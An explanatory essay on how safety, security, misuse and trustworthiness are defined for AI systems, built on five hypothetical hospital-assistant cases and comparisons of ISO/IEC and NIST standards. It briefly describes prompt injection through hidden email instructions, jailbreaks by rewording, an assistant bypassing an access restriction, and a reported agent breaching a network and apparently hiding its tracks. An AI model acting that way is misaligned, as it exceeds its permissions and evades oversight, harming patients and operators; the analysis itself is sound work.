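# Safety, Security and Deliberate Misuse: The Words Used to Say That an AI System Can Be Trusted

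## Safety, security and trustworthiness: the basic ideas and five test cases

People who build, buy and regulate artificial intelligence (AI) systems use the words safety, security and trustworthiness to say that others can depend on those systems. In the older engineering usage, which *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) summarises, safety means protection from unintended harm and security means protection from deliberate harm. Trustworthiness is broader, and means that a system meets the expectations of those who depend on it in a way that they can check.

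The first two meanings are less settled in AI. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) looked at how the field of AI safety describes itself and found no consensus on what belongs to it. An influential research agenda from 2016 covers "unintended and harmful behavior", while Wikipedia's entry includes misuse as well as accidents. So a company that calls its model safe may mean that it seldom makes dangerous mistakes, that it gives criminals little help, or both. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the field's boundary matters because it affects which research gets priority and which researchers politicians listen to.

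### Harm, risk and what people put up with

In the plain engineering sense, harm is injury to people or damage to property or the environment, such as a scalded hand or a flooded kitchen. Writers on AI often use the word more broadly. In *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, the safety engineer Habli (2024) lists discrimination, misinformation, violations of privacy and threats to democratic institutions among these broader harms, and thinks AI safety should take them seriously. A leaked medical file may not count as a harm under the narrower definition, because the leak causes no physical injury or property damage.

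Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, most simply by multiplying the two. Suppose that in a given month one cook in ten nicks a finger and one in 100,000 sets the kitchen on fire. If a burnt kitchen is 10,000 times as bad as a nick, the two risks are equal, because 0.1 × 1 and 0.00001 × 10,000 both come to 0.1. Finding the numbers is the hard part. Habli points out that the developers of general-purpose AI often avoid specifying what it is for, and that an organisation deploying it often has no access to the model or its training data. This makes it hard for the organisation to estimate the probability of harm.

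Risk can't be reduced to zero, and people mostly don't ask for that. They drive to work knowing that cars kill. A tolerable risk is one that people accept in a given setting, and engineers call something "safe" when its risk is no higher than that. The general public often takes "safe" to mean protected from every hazard. *Safety aspects* (2014), an ISO/IEC guide for people who draft standards, calls that a misunderstanding. Habli also asks who finds a risk unacceptable and what else they should take into account, which engineers can't settle alone. A hospital may gladly accept a small error rate to save nurses time, but the errors affect its patients.

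### Accidents, attacks and misuse

A car can do harm in several ways. If the brakes fail on a hill, that is an accident. If an enemy of the driver cuts the brake line, that is an attack on the system. If a thief drives a working car through a shop window, that is deliberate misuse, and the thief needs the brakes to work as much as any other driver does. A driver who tows a heavier trailer than the handbook allows, to save a second trip, is also misusing the car but means no harm. Standards writers call this "reasonably foreseeable misuse" because the manufacturer could have predicted it.

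Safety and security differ mainly in whether the harm is intended. In Habli's account, unintended harm is a safety accident or incident, while deliberate and malicious harm is a security event. Malice matters because some deliberate harm, such as a surgeon's incision, isn't malicious.

Protecting anything against malicious people requires some description of them, which security engineers call a threat model. A thin cable lock will stop a passer-by with bare hands but not a thief with bolt cutters, so a cyclist learns very little from "this lock is secure" until somebody specifies the thief. In its security guidance, Microsoft asks who the adversary is, what they are trying to achieve and how the system could help them, whether or not it was meant to. Harding and Kirk-Giannini explain that a threat model in AI research specifies the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

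The same thinking applies when the malicious person is a user of the system. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline for developers, stresses that misuse risk depends on the motives, resources and constraints of the people who might misuse a model, and on society's defences, as well as on the model itself. For chemical and biological weapons, the draft describes several kinds of non-state actor, from an organised violent group with some money to a lone person with little expertise. It suggests assessing each by scientific skill, available time, access to materials, and ability to obtain and use a model. A model that adds nothing to a trained chemist's knowledge could still be a real help to someone with little expertise.

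The last basic term, assurance, concerns the reasons for believing a claim. One definition in the glossary of NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim has been or will be achieved. A seller who tells a used-car buyer that the brakes will last another year has made a claim. A mechanic's measurement of the brake pads is evidence. The argument connecting them is that pads this thick, on a car driven this much, usually last longer than a year. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), an international standard for the vocabulary of assurance, also uses claims, evidence and arguments. The result is a degree of confidence, seldom certainty. If the mechanic measured only the front pads, the buyer should be less confident, however careful the measurement was.

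### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude towards a person or thing, while trustworthiness is a property of that person or thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* explains how either can exist without the other. A patient who trusts a doctor after seeing convincing but forged certificates has good evidence, so the trust is justified, but it is misplaced because the doctor is a fraud. People can also refuse to rely on someone who would have served them well. A campaign to raise public trust in AI could therefore succeed without making any system more trustworthy.

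We also usually trust someone or something to do a particular task. In her 2013 talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill looks for competence, honesty and reliability. She says she has competent and honest friends whom she would not trust to post a letter, because they forget. A hospital's AI assistant might be excellent at summarising referral letters but hopeless at arithmetic. The phrase "trustworthy AI" doesn't specify the task, so the listener has to supply it.

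Some philosophers would rather not speak of trusting machines at all. Most of them hold that trust is more than reliance. People rely on an alarm clock, but when it breaks they feel disappointed, not betrayed. *(E)-Trust and Its Function (2023)* goes further, arguing that trust helps people cope with being vulnerable only if whoever they trust can respond to that trust. Narrow AI systems can't, so on this view people should instead trust those who can answer for the systems. That seems right about blame, since the family of a patient harmed by an AI tool will want answers from the hospital and the vendor. But it mostly doesn't affect how engineers use "trustworthy", which means only that the system does what people expect of it and that someone can check.

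### Why "safe" works as a signal

Often the listener can't check the claim. The economist George Akerlof described the problem this causes in the used-car market, where some cars are "lemons", with defects the buyer discovers only later. Suppose half the cars for sale are lemons worth 2,000 dollars to a buyer and half are good cars worth 10,000. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average, 6,000. Owners who value their good cars at 8,000 then keep them, so the share of lemons rises, the price drops again, and eventually only lemons are for sale. As *A Market for Lemons?* (2024) explains, sellers of good cars can resist this by signalling quality to buyers.

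A warranty is a good signal of quality because it costs the seller of a bad car more than it costs the seller of a good one. The word "safe" is a much weaker signal, because a careless vendor can use it as easily as a careful one unless a regulator, a court or a disappointed customer can later show that it was false. That is difficult to show if nobody agreed what the word meant.

Buyers of AI may be worse off than buyers of cars. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, note that users often can't verify an AI system's quality even after using it, and that suppliers have reason to publish flattering information and withhold the rest. They tested how people cope in a small artificial market. Participants worked through three tasks, including spotting fake hotel reviews, and in each of ten rounds could hand the decision to an AI system from a pool that contained bad systems,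 or "lemons". With no information about the systems, people used AI too little when lemons were rare and too much when they were common. Showing participants only each system's accuracy score helped them avoid lemons well enough to offset a doubling in the number of lemons.

Full information helped less than one might expect. In a market full of lemons, participants who had it avoided the bad systems, but they delegated only about 58% of predictions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and lost around 20% compared with delegating everything. The tasks were low-stakes, and "quality" meant one score for accuracy and another for data, so the figures are weak evidence about hospitals. Still, a single specific number helped buyers a lot, which is some reason to prefer specific claims to a general "safe".

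### Five cases at one hospital

*Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports a survey of 250 health security and AI strategy officials, conducted for Imprivata, a digital security company with an interest in the subject. It found that 28% of health organisations already had AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) in regular use, and another 44% were piloting or testing them. Suppose a hospital has bought an AI assistant that can read files, run code and send email, and five things go wrong on different days.

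1. Accident: a clerk asks the assistant to clear out duplicate files. It misreads the request and deletes patient records.
2. Good-faith misuse: the instructions tell staff not to rely on the assistant for doses. A nurse does so anyway, meaning only to help the patient, and the dose is wrong.
3. Attack on the system: an outsider sends an email with instructions hidden in the text. The assistant processes the email, follows the instructions and leaks patient records.
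4. Deliberate misuse: a user asks for help writing malicious software, and gets it.
5. Unauthorised action by the system: the assistant needs data from a folder that is closed to it. Nobody tells it to break in, but it gets round the access restriction to finish its task.

Most of these cases resemble real events. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports an incident like case 1 in a different industry, in which an AI coding agent wiped a company's database in nine seconds in April 2026. Case 2 has only a loosely similar counterpart. *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data* (Diaz, 2026) describes a worker who put patient data into an AI tool that the institution had not approved. As in case 2, the trouble began with how a member of staff used an AI tool, but the result was a privacy problem rather than a wrong dose.

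In Bettelheim's article, experts warn of case 3, in which an outsider could take over a physician's bot by feeding it prompts and have it look up sensitive information. Case 5 happened in the summer of 2026, when an OpenAI agent researching public health spending in Australia breached non-public parts of a government network. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's account in the same article, the agent also appeared to try to hide its tracks.

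Developers train models to refuse requests like the one in Case 4, but the U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft called safeguards of this kind often brittle, because a model that declines a harmful request will often comply once the user rewords it. Unlike the other cases, Case 4 harms the people who receive the software. The hospital and its patients may never notice anything, and the assistant worked very well from the user's point of view.

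Real events don't always fit a single case. Bettelheim reports that in 2024 an automated note-taking agent joined a meeting of hospital physicians in Ontario through a recurring calendar invitation. It transcribed what they said about seven patients and emailed a summary to all 65 people on the invitation, some of whom no longer worked at the hospital. This is closest to case 1, but the agent hadn't obviously misread anything, since such software is meant to join meetings and send out summaries. The event also counts as an accident only if a loss of privacy counts as a harm.

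Someone who hears that the hospital's assistant is "safe" can ask which of the five cases the claim covers. Stanford HAI's *What is AI Safety?*, a glossary entry from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, puts accidents, misuse and loss of human control under safety, which closely match cases 1, 4 and 5. If safety means only protection from unintended harm, it covers cases 1 and 2 but not 3 and 4. Case 5 is hard to classify under that definition, because nobody intended it but unauthorised access is a classic security concern. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft covers deliberate misuse and excludes accidental harms.

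The other question is what evidence the claim implies. "Verifiably safe" and "demonstrably safe" both suggest that evidence exists, but it could be anything from a mathematical proof to a batch of tests or a year of uneventful use. The right kind depends on the case. A year of logs with no wrongly deleted records is decent evidence about case 1 but poor evidence about case 3, because an attacker can keep rewriting the email until one version works.

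## Two ways to separate safety from security, and why misuse falls between them

Engineers have two main tests for whether a problem belongs to safety or security. The first is based on intent, with accidents belonging to safety and hostile acts to security. The second is based on direction, with safety protecting the world from the system and security protecting the system from the world. Both tests put a failed brake under safety and a stolen password under security. They disagree when a person uses a working AI system to write malicious software, which is a security problem by intent but a safety problem by direction. This disagreement is one reason people can't settle what "AI safety" covers.

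The terms "safety" and "security" caused confusion long before anyone applied them to AI. In *The SEMA referential framework*, Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet (2010) compared how engineers in power grids, nuclear power and telecommunications define them, and found inconsistencies and overlaps. They were worried about critical infrastructure because people from several disciplines have to work together on it, and a misunderstanding early in a design wastes time or leaves a risk unaddressed.

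Some languages have one word for both safety and security. Kriaa (2016), in *Joint safety and security modeling for risk assessment in cyber physical systems*, gives the German *Sicherheit* and the Spanish *seguridad*. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, add the Chinese *anquan* and the Russian *bezopasnost*, and describe how the shared word mattered in nuclear diplomacy. The United States often found it easier to share safety technology than security technology, because sharing security technology could expose weaknesses in its own systems. Negotiators therefore had to be clear about which was on offer.

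### Sorting by intent

Burns, McDermid and Dobson were using the intent test in 1992. According to *Revisiting the Relationship Between Safety and Security* (Karanikas, 2018), they classed an event as a security matter if somebody intended its bad consequences and as a safety matter otherwise.

The nuclear industry has a good reason to sort events this way. A release of radiation does the same damage whether a valve stuck or a saboteur opened it, so the direction of the harm can't separate safety from security. *A comparative approach to nuclear safety and nuclear security* (2009), from the French nuclear risk institute IRSN, describes "similar risks but different causes" and a common purpose of protecting people and the environment.

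*AI Safety vs. AI Security*, by the computer scientists Lin, Sun and Shroff, uses intent to distinguish safety from security. Under its definitions, an AI system is safe if it avoids "causing unintended harmful outcomes to individuals, environments, or institutions", even when its inputs, goals, training data or deployment conditions are uncertain. It is secure if it remains "resilient against intentional attacks on its data, algorithms, or operations", so that it keeps its confidentiality, integrity and availability when adversaries are present. Roughly, this means that secrets stay secret, nobody tampers with the system, and it works when people need it.

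A person can intend an action without intending its outcome, though, and many accidents start with a deliberate act that turns out to be a mistake. Karanikas concludes that the intent test works only if it is applied to the outcome and not the action. The nurse in case 2 meant to rely on the assistant for a dose but didn't mean the dose to be wrong, so case 2 is still a safety case. Investigators don't always follow this rule. Karanikas finds it strange that they treated the crash of Germanwings flight 9525 as a safety event, even though the co-pilot crashed the plane deliberately.

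Some failures also fall between accident and attack. In a 2025 talk, also called *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin arranged causes of failure along a line, with broken hardware at one end, poor maintenance in the middle and targeted attacks at the other. Qi and colleagues describe casual users who feed a chatbot hostile inputs out of curiosity or for fun, and cite the failure of Microsoft's chatbot Tay as an example. These users may not intend any harm, but their inputs can look just like an attacker's.

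Case 5, in which the assistant bypassed an access restriction, was an accident if only people's intentions count. Someone who thinks an AI system can have its own intentions might disagree.

### Sorting by direction

SEMA stands for System, Environment, Malicious and Accidental, where the environment is everything outside the system, including people. In Karanikas's summary, the framework combines both tests. Security risks are malicious, start in the environment and may harm the system, while safety risks are accidental, start in the system and may harm the environment.

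The direction of harm can also separate safety from security without considering intent. Zhao (2026), in *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, takes a short version of this distinction from Bloomfield and Rushby, who work on assurance: safety concerns the harm a system does to its environment, and security concerns the harm the environment does to the system. Zhao likes its simplicity but says it isn't a complete definition.

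Qi and colleagues give similar definitions. They write that safety work mostly means "preventing harm that a system might inflict upon the external environment", while security work mostly means "protecting the system itself against harm and exploitation from malicious external actors". Only the definition of security refers to intent, through the word "malicious". Their definition of safety covers harm to the outside world whatever its cause. They treat the presence of an adversary as a separate question, and observe that safety research has mostly assumed there isn't one, although this is changing.

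The direction test depends on where the system ends. Karanikas gives two counterexamples. In 1984, two of Indira Gandhi's own bodyguards assassinated her, which shows that an attack can come from inside a system. The Fukushima nuclear disaster of 2011 was a safety event that started with a disturbance from outside the plant, so harm from the environment to the system isn't always a security matter.

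The same difficulty arises at the hospital. If the system is the AI assistant, the records it deletes in case 1 are outside the system, so the harm is to the world. But if the system is the hospital's whole computer network, the records are part of it, and the network has damaged itself. If we treat the assistant alone as the system, we can classify the five cases as follows.

| | Harm to the world | Harm to the system |
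|---|---|---|
| Accidental | Case 1 (deleted records), case 2 (wrong dose) and case 5 (access restriction bypassed). Safety by both tests. | None of the five. A burst pipe that floods the assistant's server would go here. Safety by intent, security by direction alone. |
| Intentional | Case 4 (malicious software). Security by intent, safety by direction. | Case 3 (hidden instructions), which goes on to harm the world. Security by both tests. |

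There is little argument about the flooded server, although some engineers would call it a security problem. Karanikas cites the engineering company ABB, which counts interference with a system's proper operation, intentional or not, as a security problem.

### Why deliberate misuse gets two answers

Case 4 is a security matter by the intent test, because the user intends harm. But it is a safety matter by the direction test, because nobody has damaged the assistant and the harm falls on people outside it.

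Read strictly, the definitions by Lin and colleagues place the simplest version of case 4 under neither safety nor security. The user intends the harm, and a plain request for malicious software isn't an attack on the assistant's data, algorithms or operations. Judging intent by the developer instead of the user would make this harm a safety failure, but it would do the same for the harm from every attack, since developers don't intend attacks on their systems either. Intent would then no longer separate safety from security.

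Lin and colleagues place some misuse under safety and some under security. They count it as misuse in a safety context when a user relies on wrong medical advice that a chatbot gave because of gaps in its training data, and as misuse in a security context when an attacker forces a chatbot past its filters to get malicious code. Their list of chatbot problems puts avoiding "inherently harmful instructions" under safety and preventing deliberate misuse for malicious code under security, although both entries could describe the same conversation.

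Qi and colleagues argue that preventing malicious use takes both safety and security work. Safety aims to stop AI systems causing harm, so training a model to refuse harmful requests is safety work. But a determined user will look for an input that gets past the refusal (a jailbreak), and defending against jailbreaks is security work. In case 4, if the assistant writes the software at the first request, its safeguard was missing or weak. If the user has to break the safeguard first, they have also attacked the system, so case 4 also belongs in the same box as case 3.

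This helps to explain a dispute about how much jailbreaks matter. Critics noted that when a jailbroken model explained how to build a bomb, the answer was usually too naive and impractical to be a real hazard. Qi and colleagues reply that, from a security point of view, the safeguard is worth protecting in itself, so breaking it is a failure whatever the answer contains. Both could be right about the models of 2024, because the critics were measuring harm to the world and the security researchers were measuring damage to the system. The critics' point weakens as models become more capable, which is why Qi and colleagues wanted researchers to study the safeguards early.

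Other writers separate the two by the direction of harm. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) uses safety as the umbrella term for preventing unacceptable outcomes to people, organisations or society, "whether accidental or adversarial". Security means protecting the system and its assets from adversaries. Under these definitions, case 4 is plainly a safety matter, and case 3 is a security failure that leads to a safety harm. The definitions make clear that safety includes misuse, though whether it should is a separate question.

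The choice of test can also affect who gets research money. According to Qi and colleagues, the US National Science Foundation's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme explicitly excluded research on securing such systems against adversaries. A slide in Lin's talk includes the complaint that proposals about secure learning-enabled systems "were all declined". A researcher who thought "safe" included "secure" could have spent months on an ineligible application.

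### When an attack harms the world

Case 3 is a security matter by both tests, but the attack also affects the world outside the assistant, because it leaks patients' records. Qi and colleagues describe the general pattern as a chain in which an adversary causes a security failure, the system then behaves abnormally, and the resulting damage to its surroundings falls within the scope of safety. A security failure doesn't always lead to such damage, since an attacker may steal a model's secret instructions without hurting anyone.

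The chain is more obvious with machines that move. Lin and colleagues give the example of an attacker who hijacks a self-driving car and makes it crash. Zhao adds trains whose brakes fail after a cyberattack and medical devices that deliver the wrong dose. If the hidden instructions in case 3 told the hospital's assistant to change a dose, the patient would be hurt just as in case 2, and the treating doctor might not be able to tell which had happened.

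An argument that a system is safe can therefore fail because of a security hole. Zhao imagines a developer who argues that an automated vehicle has a protection against every hazard on its list. An attacker then bypasses the check on software updates and installs one that changes how readily the car recognises objects ahead. The list may have covered every accidental hazard, but reviewers who looked only at the list wouldn't have asked who could send the car an update.

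Safety measures can also create openings for attackers. Zhao mentions emergency maintenance passwords and remote diagnostic connections, which help engineers deal with a fault quickly but may also help an intruder. Karanikas, citing Baird, reports a more general conflict: a product that is easy to use is often safer but usually easier to exploit.

### Noise and forgers

Engineers separate accidents from attacks, even though both can hurt the same patient in the same way, because the two call for different defences. The blog post *Security and safety* (Cuoq, 2012) described safety work as a struggle against "a harsh but neutral universe". Rust can weaken a bridge, for example, but it isn't aimed at the weakest bolt, as an attack might be.

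Lin and colleagues illustrate the difference with a message Alice sends to Bob. Electrical noise may corrupt it on the way, so Alice adds a checksum, a short number she calculates from the message using a public formula. Bob does the same calculation on what he receives. If his number differs from hers, he knows something went wrong.

A simple version of the formula might add up the digits. Alice sends 410 with the checksum 5. If noise turns the message into 710, Bob calculates 8, sees that it isn't 5 and asks her to send it again. But if Eve wants to deceive Bob, she can intercept the message and change both 410 to 710 and the checksum to 8. Bob won't notice the change because the checksum matches the message.

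A better checksum doesn't solve this. A 32-bit checksum is excellent protection against noise, since a completely scrambled message will pass by luck only about once in 4.3 billion times. But Eve's forgery passes every time, because she knows the formula and can calculate the right checksum.

To stop her, Alice and Bob agree on a key that Eve doesn't know, and Alice calculates a message authentication code from the message and the key together. Eve can still change the message, but without the key she can't produce the code that goes with it. The code also catches noise, but Alice and Bob have to share the key and keep it secret, which is wasted effort if nobody wants to deceive them.

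### One harmful prompt in 100,000

The same difference appears in the arithmetic of AI failures. Suppose that 1 prompt in 100,000 triggers a harmful answer from a model. Suppose also that prompts are independent draws, so that each has the same small chance whatever came before it. The chance of sending *n* prompts without meeting a harmful answer is then 0.99999 multiplied by itself *n* times, and the chance of meeting at least one is

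1 − 0.99999ⁿ.

For an ordinary user who sends 10,000 prompts, this comes to about 9.5%. For someone who uses a program to try 300,000 prompts at random on the same model, it comes to about 95%.

Real people don't draw prompts at random. A nurse who asks about doses every day may hit the same fault repeatedly, while a colleague who only drafts letters never does, so 9.5% is at best an average. Attackers improve their odds by learning from near misses. If a guided search raises the chance of success to 1 in 1,000 per prompt, about 3,000 prompts give a 95% chance of at least one success. An attacker who finds a prompt that works reliably can then use it every day and publish it for others. Qi and colleagues give the example of a fault that might occur by accident one time in a million, but that an attacker who controls what leads to it can exploit every time.

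Making the model better helps, but how much depends on who is using it. If the developer cuts the failure rate to 1 in a million, the ordinary user's risk drops to about 1%. The random searcher's chance of finding a failure with 300,000 prompts drops to about 26%. Getting back to 95% would take about 3 million prompts, which gives the developer more time to notice and block the account. The improvement doesn't stop a person who already knows a prompt that still works.

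Qi and colleagues express this as two mathematical problems. The goal in safety work is usually to minimise the average loss over the inputs a system is likely to receive, while the goal in security work is to minimise the largest loss an adversary can cause. If a harmful answer counts as a loss of 1 and any other answer as 0, the average loss falls from 0.00001 in the original example to 0.000001 after the improvement, but the largest loss stays at 1.

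Not everyone agrees that probabilities belong in security. *The Notion of Security Risk*, a chapter on the treatment of cybersecurity in international standards, objects to defining security risk as a combination of probability and severity, because it considers probability misplaced there. Kriaa agrees that accident rates are fairly stable, which makes past accidents a reliable guide, while the chance of an attack depends on the attacker's skill and motivation. Her method nevertheless estimates probabilities for both. The calculation above suggests that a probability can be useful if it comes with a threat model. The 95% figure means very little without the assumption that the attacker is a random searcher with 300,000 tries.

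A safeguard that attackers can beat may still be worth having. Qi and colleagues give the example of watermarks, hidden marks that identify text or images as the work of AI. An attacker with enough information can remove the mark from a text by rewording it, so watermarks are poor security, but they still help readers when nobody has tried to remove them. Defences against attackers can also make ordinary use worse. Adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs designed to fool it, makes the model harder to fool but can reduce its accuracy on normal inputs. A hospital that chose its assistant only for its resistance to attack might get more wrong answers in ordinary use.

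## How standards bodies define safety, security and misuse

Standards bodies mostly define safety by the kind of harm and the amount of risk that people accept, without reference to intent. They deal with criminals in their guidance on which uses of a product its maker has to consider. Whether deliberate misuse counts as a safety problem therefore depends more on how a standard defines "misuse" than on how it defines "safety".

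Many of the definitions come from two international bodies, ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission). They publish their joint work on information technology under the label ISO/IEC.

### Guide 51 and tolerable risk

*Safety aspects* (ISO/IEC Guide 51) defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". A risk is tolerable if it is "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society". Harm means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment.

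These definitions don't mention intent, so on their own they could cover accidents, attacks and crimes. A kitchen knife, for example, injures a person whether it slips or someone uses it to stab them.

They do exclude some kinds of harm. The leak of patient records in case 3 falls outside safety under Guide 51 because it injures nobody and breaks nothing, not because an attacker caused it. A clerk emailing the same records to the wrong address would fall outside too. If the hidden instructions changed a dose and hurt a patient, the harm would count.

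Case 1, in which the assistant deletes patient records, is less clear. The deletion damages property if data count as property, which the definition doesn't settle. It could also damage someone's health, since a doctor who can't see a patient's allergies may prescribe the wrong drug.

Guide 51 also describes how to reduce risk to a tolerable level. The hospital or its vendor would first identify who is likely to use the assistant and who else it affects. They would then identify the intended use and the reasonably foreseeable misuse, list the hazards, and estimate the risk from each. They would reduce any risk that isn't tolerable and then assess it again.

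The probability of harm depends on how often people are exposed to the hazard, how often something then goes wrong, and how likely they are to avoid or limit the damage. Suppose nurses ask the assistant for 1,000 doses a month, although the instructions tell them not to. If it gets 1 in 100 wrong and pharmacists catch nine in ten of the errors, about one wrong dose a month reaches a patient. A second check that catches nine in ten of the remaining errors would cut this to about one every ten months, but somebody would still have to decide whether that is tolerable.

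This calculation includes the nurses only because someone thought to list "asks about doses" as a foreseeable misuse. It would include a user who asks for malicious software only if someone listed that request too.

Guide 51 advises standards writers to avoid using "safety" and "safe" as descriptions when they add no useful information. It recommends "protective helmet" over "safety helmet", and "slip resistant floor-covering" over "safe floor-covering". By the same reasoning, "an assistant that sends every dose to a pharmacist" is a better product description than "a safe assistant".

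The same passage explains "safe" as protected from "recognized hazards that are likely to cause harm". The word "recognized" makes this a weaker claim than freedom from intolerable risk. After AI systems are released, people keep discovering new ways for them to fail, and a system could be safe in this weaker sense mainly because nobody had looked hard for hazards.

### TS 5723 and its borrowed definitions

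ISO/IEC's vocabulary *Trustworthiness* (2022), also known as TS 5723, treats safety and security as two of the characteristics that can make a system trustworthy. It defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way. It gives fifteen examples of characteristics, including accuracy, privacy, controllability and usability, and notes that different ones matter for different products. For example, accuracy matters for a pocket calculator but privacy hardly does, while both matter for a hospital assistant.

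The committee took its definitions of these characteristics from existing ISO and IEC vocabularies, choosing the ones that best fitted the context. The definitions of safety and security came from different documents and don't fit together very well.

TS 5723 takes its definition of safety from ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207, a standard on how organisations develop and maintain software. A safe system does not, "under defined conditions", lead to a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment. *トラストワージネス*, the Japanese Standards Association's draft edition of TS 5723, records one change from the source, which had defined safety as an expectation about a system rather than a property of it. The change is an improvement, because a hospital can expect an assistant to behave well when it will not.

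Unlike Guide 51, this definition doesn't mention tolerable risk. A car endangers life to some degree whenever it moves, so on a strict reading no moving car is safe. Only the phrase "under defined conditions" can keep the definition from being that strict, so whether a system counts as safe depends largely on who defines the conditions. If the vendor's conditions require staff to follow the instructions, the nurse in case 2 didn't meet them, and the wrong dose doesn't count against the assistant's safety. If the conditions include anything a logged-in user might type, they cover both the nurse and the user who asks for malicious software in case 4.

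The definition of security in clause 3.2.18 covers resistance to intentional, unauthorised acts designed to harm or damage a system. JSA attributes the definition to ISO/IEC's *Software and systems engineering* (2020), a standard on tools for verifying software. That standard lists proof tools and model checkers under safety, and tools for vulnerability analysis and threat modelling under security. The definition concentrates on attacks against code because it was written for people who look for vulnerabilities in code.

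This definition combines the intent test with the direction test, since the act must be intentional and aimed at the system. The act must also be unauthorised. Case 4 fails the direction test because the user does not want to damage the assistant. Case 3 clearly fits only if "the system" includes the records, because the outsider wants the records and may not care what happens to the assistant.

TS 5723 defines information security separately, using the ISO/IEC 27000 definition, as preserving the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. This definition doesn't require an attacker. The deleted records in case 1 are no longer available, so case 1 is a failure of information security but not of security. A vendor could therefore truthfully report no security failures that month even though the hospital had an information security failure.

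ISO/IEC closed a review of TS 5723 in December 2025, and the 2022 edition remains the published one.

### Where NIST puts misuse

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the agency's AI Risk Management Framework, lists "safe" and "secure and resilient" as two of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. The other five concern reliability, accountability, explainability, privacy and fairness.

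NIST quotes the TS 5723 definition of "safe". NIST's practical advice includes giving deployers clear information about responsible use, testing systems in realistic settings, monitoring them, and being able to shut them down when they depart from what people intended or expected. It also recommends learning from safety work in transport and healthcare. This is good advice for cases 1 and 2, but clear information about responsible use is less helpful against the user in case 4, who may already understand the instructions.

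NIST calls a system secure if it has protections that "prevent unauthorized access and use" and so preserve its confidentiality, integrity and availability. This definition does not exactly match either of those in TS 5723. The typical concerns are inputs designed to fool a model, tampering with training data, and theft of a model or its data.

The hospital would have to stretch this definition to call case 4 a failure of the assistant's security. If the hospital forbids staff to write malicious software, using the assistant to write it is unauthorized. But the purpose of preventing unauthorized use in this definition is to keep the system confidential, intact and available, and it remained all three while it wrote the software.

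NIST mentions abuse and misuse in the chapter only when discussing resilience, which it extends to "unexpected or adversarial use (or abuse or misuse) of the model or data". It also writes that security includes resilience, so misuse is formally part of security. But NIST describes resilience as the ability to return to normal function after an unexpected adverse event. That description doesn't fit case 4, because the assistant never stopped functioning when it wrote the malicious software.

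A defender of the framework could reply that refusing harmful requests is part of the assistant's normal function. A user who tricks it into complying disrupts that function, and the vendor restores it by repairing the refusal. This argument works for a jailbreak but not for an assistant that nobody trained to refuse, because there is no refusal to restore.

Later NIST work also associates abuse with security. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) defines terms for attacks on AI systems and lists "abuse" among its keywords, beside data poisoning and evasion. *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS)*, a planned series of NIST guidelines, is limited to confidentiality, integrity and availability, which it applies to AI agents and other systems. NIST is revising the risk management framework, so its treatment of misuse could change.

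### Hostile inputs and functional safety

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on protective systems working correctly. For example, a factory press may have a light beam in front of it and a circuit that stops the press when a hand breaks the beam. If an AI camera replaces the beam, engineers need to know how far they can rely on the camera.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469, notes that mature functional safety standards don't cover AI and that some forbid it. It takes its main definitions from the IEC 61508 series, a set of standards for electronic protective systems. It defines safety as Guide 51 does, but counts an injury as harm only if it is physical.

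TR 5469 also differs from Guide 51 on what makes a risk tolerable. It defines a tolerable risk as one accepted on the basis of "the current state of the art", where Guide 51 refers to the values of society. Suppose most AI cameras miss one person in 10,000 and a new design misses one in a million. Under TR 5469, the risk from the older cameras could become intolerable because engineers can now do better, even if the public's attitude hasn't changed.

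Functional safety developed to address failures that nobody causes deliberately. Before programmable systems, engineers mostly worried about random hardware faults. As systems came to rely on software, they turned to mistakes in design and development.

TR 5469 nevertheless includes hostile inputs. Clause 8, on the risk factors of AI systems, has a part on "resilience to adversarial and intentional malicious inputs", alongside parts on transparency, changing environments and hardware. That part covers general mitigations and attacks on AI models. An attack is thus treated as another possible cause of failure in a protective system. If a patterned jacket makes a camera guarding a press overlook a worker, the press can crush the worker's hand whether the pattern was designed to fool the camera or does so by accident.

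Qi and colleagues described the same chain, in which an attack on a system causes a safety failure. It doesn't cover a person who uses a working system to commit a crime. In TR 5469, as in Guide 51, risk assessment covers intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse.

TR 5469 is only informative. Nemko, a certification firm, describes it as a foundation for a later specification, TS 22440. In 2024, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* project began work on a part of TS 22440 that contains requirements. The comment period for ISO/IEC's draft of a third part, on examples, closed in April 2026. The source of the borrowed definitions is also being revised, and IEC's draft, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), went out for comment in February 2025.

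### Standing on a chair and throwing it

Guide 51 and TR 5469 both rely on the idea of reasonably foreseeable misuse. Guide 51 defines this as use that the supplier did not intend but that "can result from readily predictable human behaviour". The behaviour of all types of users counts, including children, elderly people and people with disabilities.

A chair maker may intend a chair only for sitting, but has to expect that people will stand on it to change light bulbs. The maker can also predict that a few people will throw chairs at each other. The Guide 51 definition does not require the predictable behaviour to be lawful or well meant.

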